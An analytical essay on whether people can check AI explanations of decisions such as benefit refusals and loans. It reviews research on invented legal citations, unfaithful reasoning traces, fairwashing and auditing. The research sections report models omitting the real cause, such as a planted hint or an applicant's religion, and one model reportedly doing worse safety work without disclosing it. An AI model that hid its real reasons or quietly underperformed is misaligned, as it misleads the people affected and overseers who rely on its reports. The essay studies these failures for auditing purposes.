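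When the AI was wrong, 74% of the people who saw both sides chose the correct provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. At these rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. People who saw both sides also took longer, a median of 236 seconds per report instead of 204.

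The benefit of seeing both sides depended on the kind of error. When the AI favoured a provision close to the right one, such as public incitement to crime for a post that was really hate speech, people who saw both sides had about 11 times the odds of choosing correctly. The benefit was much smaller when the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, because people can often spot one without help. Sekwenz and colleagues describe some advantage for every kind of error, but their regression results imply an odds ratio of about 0.8 for irrelevant provisions, which means no benefit.

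Some of the AI's errors involved a provision that was related but too broad. In these cases, seeing both sides did not make people more restrained. Of those who saw both sides, 91.7% chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single recommendation, though this difference was not significant. People who saw both sides did not write better reasons for their reports either.

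The arguments may not explain all of the 28-point gain. The single recommendation was already highlighted when people opened the form, while the other version highlighted nothing, so removing the highlight might have been enough to make people think. The researchers also excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show whether either design leads people to object when nothing is wrong.

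### Looking up the law

Court papers are probably the best example of checkable reasons in everyday use. Lawyers have to cite authority for their legal arguments, and judges usually cite it for their rulings, so the other side can look it up.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers searched a legal database for the cases and could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. His mistake shows why a check has to use something other than the system's own output.

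Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors in legal papers, most of them invented citations. It listed more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. The database covers only errors that someone caught, so we can't tell from it what share of invented citations goes unnoticed.

Judges make such errors too. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had ruled against the drug company CorMedix in a suit brought by its investors. The company's lawyers wrote to him that his opinion gave the wrong outcome for three cases and included quotations that were not in the decisions it cited. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers noticed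 that his order named parties unrelated to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Both judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a staff member had used AI, ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity in the other.

These examples support the argument for error-finding, but courts are unusually good places to find errors. Each side pays trained people to look for faults in the other's papers, and the judge has to respond to what they find. A person refused a benefit has nobody to do this for her.

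Citations also make some errors much easier to catch than others. A simple search exposes an invented case, but to find that a real case does not support the point, someone has to read the decision and know enough law to see the problem. If a brief cites 30 cases, confirming that they exist takes half an hour at one minute each, while reading them takes 10 hours at 20 minutes each. CorMedix's lawyers did catch errors about what real decisions contained. But a misquotation is easier to prove than a misreading, because two lawyers can read the same paragraph of a judgment and honestly disagree about what it supports.

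As AI systems get better at citing real sources, the remaining errors will tend to be the kind that takes more work to check. Fewer invented citations would therefore not necessarily mean that legal papers had become more accurate.

### Whether readers look

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in which about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, only 39% of participants opened even one source.

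Readers may not check an explanation because checking is often not worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation against those of simply relying on the AI. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. People who ignore an explanation may therefore have judged correctly that reading it would take more effort than it would save or repay.

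The same reasoning applies to a claimant who has lost £1,000. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the agency made a mistake, and a 30% chance that she could find the mistake and get it corrected if there is one. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.3 × £1,000 = £15 to her, which may not justify spending an afternoon reading the regulations. A letter that quotes the figure and the rule makes checking quicker and more likely to succeed. If she can see that the figure is wrong, her estimate of the chance of a mistake rises from 5% to almost 100%, which gives her a very good reason to act.

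Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered by accident how little people read an AI's explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong option. Of the participants who saw it, 87% didn't follow it. Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

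The hidden instruction makes participants look more careless than they were, because it was in the easiest case and the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, so they had no reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means people read less closely even when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

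A claimant who gets a refusal is in a better position to notice a mistake, because she presumably applied believing she qualified, and the letter contradicts that belief. She has much less reason to study a letter that awards her too much, even though the agency may later ask for the money back.

People can also read an explanation without checking it. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent four times as long on their final choice with a written explanation as with none. Among those with no experience of AI, the written explanations persuaded 76.7% to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% to switch when the AI was wrong and they were right. These people read the explanations but got almost no help from them in telling good advice from bad.

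People sometimes avoid looking at an AI's reasons because of what they might learn. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants (2,512 of them, according to Rand's article *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2026) acted as loan officers for a real American lender. They saw pairs of requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people, and an AI rated one borrower in each pair low risk and the other high risk. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white, participants were more likely to overrule it.

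*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that about 80% of people chose to see the AI's risk ratings of borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the ratings and more likely to skip the explanations. In one version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. That gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so they were not just avoiding extra reading.

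A caseworker whose managers reward her for cutting spending might do the same. The rejected borrower has the opposite incentive, because evidence of bias would help her challenge the refusal. Showing explanations only to staff, who may have a reason to ignore problems, therefore withholds them from people who have a reason to check them.

Yet even people who would benefit from an explanation may underestimate its value. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was the reason for a borrower's high-risk rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be wrong. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when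 the researchers took them through how the two pieces of information fitted together.

The claimant who lives with her sister may likewise not connect what she knows with what the letter says. The agency could make the connection for her by writing, "We counted the income of the person you live with because we have recorded her as your partner. If she is not, tell us."

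## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A letter can give the claimant something easy to check and still misdescribe how the agency reached its decision. Suppose the agency writes that it treated her sister as her partner. She proves this is wrong, but the agency refuses her again because the model had actually counted her postcode against her. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case and the American rules on credit refusals both require decision-makers to give the real grounds, but neither gives people a way to tell whether they have done so.

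### Faithful, plausible and sound

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Neither property depends on whether the decision was right. A stated reason is sound if its facts are true and justify the result under the rules that apply.

The table uses the invented benefit, which has an income limit of £1,000 a month.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
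|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The system refused because the payslip shows £1,400. The letter gives that figure. | The system treated a sister as a partner. The letter gives that as the ground. |
| **Unfaithful** | The system marked the claimant down for her postcode. The letter cites her income of £1,400, which is true and over the limit. | The system marked the claimant down for her postcode. The letter cites an income of £2,400, but she earns £240. |

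The woman who earns £240 can disprove the letter with a payslip, so she catches a mistake even though the letter doesn't give the real reason for the refusal. The claimant who lives with her sister gets a letter that accurately explains why she was refused, and it may persuade her that a wrong decision is right.

Readers can also draw false conclusions from a faithful explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation did not contain what they wanted to know, they often filled the gap with their own assumptions without noticing. For example, someone who learns that a factor counted against her might conclude that she should increase it, though the explanation does not establish this.

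The mistake is hardest for any reader to catch when the claimant's income really is £1,400. The refusal is correct, so the claimant has no reason to object, and nobody learns that the postcode affected the decision. The next claimant from that postcode may earn only £900 and still be refused, with another plausible reason given.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up what produced a language model's answer, so they set up cases in which they know part of the cause in advance. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question and the model answers B. They then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then read the reasoning trace. If it justifies C using only chemistry and never mentions the professor, it is unfaithful. The disclosure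 rate is the share of changed answers whose trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put misleading cues into prompts and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it.

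In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts both studies and reports a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers to the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%.

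The disclosure rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. The model disclosed the hint in its trace 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. A benefits system is much more likely to receive the last two kinds of hint, as a caseworker's note or an earlier refusal on file.

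The table gives Young's results for five of the models. The second scoring method used keywords, then a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The last column comes from a cruder keyword count, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

| Model | Trace discloses hint (Claude as judge) | Trace discloses hint (second method) | Final answer mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|
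| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

The rise in disclosure rates between 2025 and 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that traces became more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 39% to 74.8% even though it was nominally the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the judge applied a broader standard. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate by the second method but only the seventh highest by the first. A single disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence about how far to believe a model's trace.

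The last column matters more to people outside the agency. Across all 12 models, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint by the keyword count, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what their traces acknowledge. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for a single option, so short final answers left out almost everything, including the hint. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

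Planted hints are artificial, but a similar test works on ordinary decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university places. They changed one detail of an application at a time to see which ones shifted the decisions. They counted such a detail as hidden if the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped.

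Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. At that rate, at least 37 decisions in 1,000 would change because of that sentence. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the decisions that changed, or about 5 of the 37. The other applicants would get an accurate figure and a plausible argument that left out religion.

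The reasoning often did cite the factor that mattered. Of the combinations of model and factor that Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag, 83% were excluded because the model cited the factor too often to count as hiding it. But a model could leave the factor out of two thirds of the flipped decisions and still not count as hiding it. Some of the hidden factors were things few people would think to ask about, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

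### Cutting the trace

A second test checks whether the answer depends on the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a model's traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full trace, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote any reasons.

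The researchers also had another model insert mistakes into the reasoning traces. One question stated that 30% of people in an invented country own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original trace correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the trace continued to 6% and the original model picked 4.67% from the list of options, which shows that its answer depended on the written steps.

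The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Larger models tended to depend less on the trace, probably because they could already answer more of the questions without it.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots. This gave no improvement over having no trace, so the extra computation alone did not explain why traces help. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words.

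If cutting the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the trace was unnecessary, but it could still be accurate. Someone who knows at once that 12 × 12 is 144 can still correctly write out the multiplication afterwards. Cutting the trace is therefore a better test of whether it mattered than of whether it misleads.

A reasoning trace can also influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the explanation that follows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models disclose this influence by inserting lines into their traces, such as one telling the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the models did not disclose it. A claimant would be in a similar position if a caseworker's file note decided the case but was left out of the decision letter.

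### Predicting the next decision

The third test is whether someone who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defined the idea, and *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the model's answer about dolphins was right.

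Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. Let *A₀* be the share of related cases that readers predict correctly from the original case and the model's answer, and *A₁* the share when they also see the explanation. The score is

(*A₁* − *A₀*) / (1 − *A₀*)

Suppose a reader tries to predict how the benefits system will decide 100 claims that differ slightly from the claimant's. He gets 70 right without the letter and 79 right with it. The score is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.3, so the letter prevents 30% of his mistakes. A score of 1 means he predicts every decision correctly with the letter, and a negative score means the letter makes his predictions worse.

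Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other language models were the readers. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with human readers as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe that test's results as positive.

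But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader could reasonably accept the stated principle, and nothing in the explanation suggests that gender played a part.

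A high score does not necessarily mean that the explanation describes the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Scores fell only slightly (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example). In all five model families, the replacements kept roughly nine tenths of the benefit, although the second model had no access to how the first had decided. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. The remaining tenth is evidence that models can report something about themselves that outsiders can't work out.

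*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests are poorly suited to these explanations, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this variation affects scores for two models. On Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor would score only 77.8% because the model's answers vary. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

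Another objection applies to all three tests. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This limits what the tests can prove about the model, but it matters less to a claimant, who mainly wants to know whether changing the stated reason would change the decision.

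### The newest models

Models of late 2026 are much more capable than most of those in these experiments, and most of what is known about their faithfulness comes from the companies that make them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. Davies and Bearman wanted to see tests for three failures. A reasoning trace may justify an answer that the model had already reached. It may help the model compute an answer even though its words don't describe that computation. Or it may carry information in a code that readers don't notice. None of the three companies publishes tests that cover all three failures.

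The companies publish mixed evidence. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggests that the model's traces are less faithful in some situations than those of an earlier model. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests for its models, though it describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

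Two other changes in GPT-6 Astra could matter more in the long run. It can complete many more tasks without writing a trace, and it is much better than its predecessors at controlling what its trace contains when instructed to. Neither change shows that its traces are false, but a model that doesn't need to write anything down to reach a decision can leave the real reason out of its trace without performing worse.

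The hint test may also become harder to run. Anthropic said in its document on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test of faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues argue that such hints change capable models' answers less and less often. The test still worked on the models Young tested, where hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average. As fewer answers change, researchers have fewer and less typical cases from which to calculate a disclosure rate.

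### The dispute over reasoning traces

Many researchers treat a trace as an explanation. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that nearly a quarter of recent papers using traces also present them as a way to understand the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did so.

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to treat the text a model produces before its answer as its thinking. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't require the earlier text to be valid. That text looks like human working because the models learned from human writing. When "aha" appears in it, nothing has changed except that the text now includes that word. Readers who take it for a moment of insight will trust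 the answer for no good reason.

Their main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training example included a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took. These records follow strict rules, so a program can check whether every step in a new record is valid. Nobody can do this reliably for a page of English.

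Models trained on correct records often found the right path after writing an invalid record. The researchers then trained other models on records from different mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the problem. Those models did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The text before the answer evidently helped for some reason other than describing a way through the maze.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one explanation of why a model's stated reasons might not be its real ones. A model produces text one small piece at a time and keeps no other record of its progress, so its written reasoning serves as its memory. The information that text stores for the model need not match what the words mean in English.

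The maze models were tiny and wrote in an artificial code, so we may learn little from them about a large model writing English. When Lanham and colleagues changed a number in the television problem, the answer changed to match, as it would if the words meant what they appear to mean.

The opposing view is that a trace can be very informative if the task is too hard to do without one. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that a model can use hints like the professor's remark without working through any steps. It can take the answer from such a hint without writing about it, so it is unsurprising that the trace doesn't mention the hint.

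METR therefore gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple and others took several steps to work out. To identify when a model needed the trace, the researchers measured how often it could decipher a clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs where the model needed the trace, they found only three in which the trace might have shown neither the steps nor the use of a clue.

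METR used a looser standard than Young did. Suppose a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes in its trace that the numbers came to it in a dream, but then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. METR counted such a trace as faithful because it shows every step of the calculation, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. An explanation that meets this standard is often enough to find a mistake. If a refusal letter showed the sister's wages added to the claimant's but gave a false reason for adding them, the claimant would still learn that the agency had counted her sister's wages.

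METR also had a model read the traces and guess whether each run had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. But if only 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, about four in five of the runs it flagged would be false alarms.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers a milder defence of traces that leave things out, arguing that many omissions are gaps in an otherwise honest account. When researchers generated 16 traces for the same question, one small model had close to a 90% chance of disclosing the professor's hint in at least one of them. Two other models stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint the extra traces made almost no difference, and a claimant, who gets only one letter, would have no extra traces to check anyway.

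The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that an ordinary reader cannot take a trace at face value. METR agrees, but maintains that a reader who knows what to look for can often find it there. For an official decision, the trace's value depends on whether the task needs written steps. Working out an unusual claimant's entitlement from several regulations may well need them, so the trace deserves some weight. Marking someone down for a postcode or a foreign name does not need them, so the trace can leave out the real cause.

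Most people never see a trace. Lack and colleagues note that companies often hide it and show a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". Kambhampati and colleagues limit their criticism to full traces and regard the summaries as after-the-fact rationalisations. The letter to the claimant is usually another step removed, because someone wrote it from what the caseworker's screen displayed. Each step can leave out the real reason for the decision, even if the trace contained it.

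### Errors that need the real reason

A claimant can catch a wrong income or a wrong date in a decision letter even if the letter doesn't give the real reasons for the decision. Jessica Paine could show that she had not left the UK, regardless of how HMRC's software had used the flight record. A claimant can also catch a wrong limit or a misapplied rule if the letter states the limit or rule and she can look it up. But disproving the stated reason may not change the decision if the agency's real reason was different.

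Checking the stated reason may not reveal reliance on a forbidden factor, however, because that reason may be true and sufficient. The rejected borrower in the religion example could check the debt-to-income ratio, find it correct and reasonably give up. The borrower would learn that religion had mattered only from a faithful account, which is the kind a model's reasoning was least likely to contain. Spamann and Klöhn found that human judges also leave such factors out of their stated reasons.

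People who don't fit a statistical pattern also need the real reason. Yaojun, a vegan, will know to tell the hospital that he has too much iron only if he learns that the estimate is based on vegans having too little. If the hospital explains his score by "lifestyle and medical history", he can't tell what to correct, even if the score is wrong.

Collecting letters helps reveal a defect that spreads across many cases only if the letters give the system's real reasons. An auditor who pools 1,000 refusals that all cite income will find a pattern, but the system may have been sorting people by postcode. Comparing the decisions themselves avoids this problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing one sentence and running the model again, so they didn't have to trust any explanation. However, they could query the model thousands of times, which a rejected borrower cannot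 do.

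## What outside reviewers can detect when the explainer may mislead

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a nightclub doorman to represent a company that keeps its model private and gives people only decisions and explanations. The doorman turns a man away because of the colour of his skin. This is illegal, so he tells the man that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so everything he can check fits the explanation.

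It is provably impossible to detect a false explanation by looking at only one, even if the stated reason has to be true of the person and consistent with the decision. The company only needs to find a permitted rule that gives the same result in that one case and present it as the real one. For every permitted rule that would accept the person, an opposite rule would refuse them, so half of all permitted rules would give the result the company needs. It can choose a different rule for the next person.

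But the bouncer may then contradict himself by letting in someone else with white shoes, which would show that the shoes were not the whole reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every factor the model is allowed to use but receive different decisions. A model produces at least one such pair among all possible cases if it uses forbidden factors, and none if it ignores them.

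Suppose a lender refuses Anna a loan, writing that her income is under €1,500 a month, but accepts Ben, who earns €1,400. An income minimum of €1,500 would have excluded Ben too, so it can't be the lender's whole rule. This doesn't prove discrimination, because Ben may have savings or want a smaller loan. In that case the lender gave Anna an incomplete reason, which might still satisfy the American rules, since they require only the principal reasons. But if Ben matches Anna in everything else the lender is allowed to consider, and the only other difference is that he is a man, the lender will find the decision very hard to defend.

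The €1,500 figure makes the lender's reason easy to contradict, because one accepted applicant with a lower income is enough to disprove it. If the letter had said only "insufficient income", Ben's loan would have proved very little.

### Why contradictory pairs are hard to find

Anna probably doesn't know Ben, and the lender has no reason to introduce them. Close matches are also rare. If a lender considers 20 yes-or-no facts, there are over a million possible combinations. If all of them were equally common, the chance that at least two of 1,000 applicants matched exactly would be only about 38%. Real applicants resemble each other more than that assumes, but lenders also use exact incomes and dates, which makes matches rarer.

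Someone who can query the model can create pairs of cases instead of looking for them. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They replaced characteristics they treated as forbidden with those of another customer and counted how often the model's decision changed.

| Characteristic replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of a contradiction (derived) |
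|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

If a share *q* of pairs are contradictory, the chance of finding none of them in *n* tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The last column gives the *n* that lowers this chance to 1%. A model that discriminated more heavily would be easier to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan's figures are about one and a half times as high, apparently because they are for a 99.9% chance of finding at least one contradictory pair. A regulator could easily run 1,704 tests, but a rejected applicant could not, and a company can block anyone who sends too many queries.

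Applicants could also pool their letters, perhaps through a charity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many letters they would need. Many explanations apply to a group of similar cases, such as "we refuse people with your debts who earn under €1,500", so checking one requires other cases from the same group. The number of letters needed is roughly inversely proportional to the group's share of all cases. A pool of 1,000 letters will include about ten from a group that makes up 1 in 100 applicants, but probably none from a group that makes up 1 in a million.

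These groups can be tiny when a model uses many facts. In one theoretical example, any simple explanation that is right about more than five sixths of its group covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases, where *d* is the number of facts. With 20 facts, that is less than one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for complex models, groups of users can never verify the explanations they receive.

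This conclusion seems too pessimistic for letters like Anna's. The calculation concerns how often a system's explanations are unreliable. Estimating that takes far more evidence than showing that one explanation is false, for which a journalist might need only Ben's case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that people can check some explanations when the data consist of a few facts.

### Choosing among true explanations

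A company may be able to mislead people without lying. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations in which everyone wants the same thing, such as developers debugging their own model, from those in which the explainer and the reader have opposed interests. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to sue would prefer to give a reason she can't contest, and it usually has many reasons to choose from.

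Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same decision by the same model and got different results for which factors mattered most. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could also produce different explanations for the same person, even when they made the same prediction. Some methods compare the applicant with a reference group, and changing that group can shift nearly all the weight from one factor to another.

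Looking for pairs of explanations that contradict each other is little help against this kind of selection, because each explanation may be true but incomplete. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that said nothing false but left out that a man would have got the loan.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision has no single true reason. If so, it is unclear what the CJEU's demand for the procedure "actually applied" would mean for such a model. Their argument is strongest for factor weights and counterfactuals. It doesn't apply to a statement such as "we recorded your income as £2,400", because the file either contains that figure or it doesn't.

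Researchers have also shown that companies could deliberately make a biased model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in 2019. The next year, Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models for which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, produced harmless-looking explanations. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later work proved that this can succeed even when the model's decisions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

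These results show what is possible, not how often companies do it. Le Merrer and Trédan recount a milder real example, in which Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook's explanations of why people saw particular adverts were incomplete and sometimes misleading.

### When the explainer doesn't know either

Honest explanations can also leave out the real problem. A developer who doesn't know that a model relies on something irrelevant can't mention it in a letter, and explanation software may not reveal it.

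Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by training image models to take shortcuts (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). One model estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. In other models the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to the category paired with that shortcut.

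The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of which parts of the image mattered, scores for how much a named concept mattered, and lists of the most influential training images. When the researchers knew about the tag and examined X-rays containing it, the maps usually highlighted it. But someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and for those images none of the methods reliably showed that the model was defective. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model was ignoring it.

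In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Among participants who weren't warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked, because these participants didn't clearly reject the model. But those who saw maps or concept scores still gave a sound model a 4, so these explanations may have helped them a little. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2.

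Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that explanations are better at confirming an auditor's suspicion than at prompting one. For example, an auditor who suspects sex discrimination knows to look for it, but wouldn't know to look for a problem involving the Irish land border without having thought of it. However, their experiments covered only images, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

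Some causes can't appear in an explanation because they aren't in the data. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a patient is ill because he smokes, but the model has only facts such as his age and blood pressure. The explanation might then give his age as the cause.

### Testing the system directly

When reviewers can submit cases to a system, Bordt and colleagues advise them to ignore its explanations and test its decisions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. Reviewers would need the same access anyway to check whether the explanations match the model.

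Whether this advice is good depends on how honest the explanations are. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how many cases an auditor must submit to learn whether a factor such as sex ever affects a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of cases that differ only in that factor. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs 459 pairs for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

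With truthful counterfactuals, a single case can be enough. Suppose the model accepts an applicant whenever

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* > 0

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *w* is its weight. The smallest overall change that reverses the decision alters every fact in proportion to its weight. If the nearest counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, its weight is zero and the model doesn't use it.

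Most models are more complicated, but truthful explanations can still save an auditor many queries. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions, and used the questions leading to each result as its explanation. For one tree trained on income data, an auditor with these explanations needed an average of 11 queries to discover that gender affected the results, compared with 248 for random testing.

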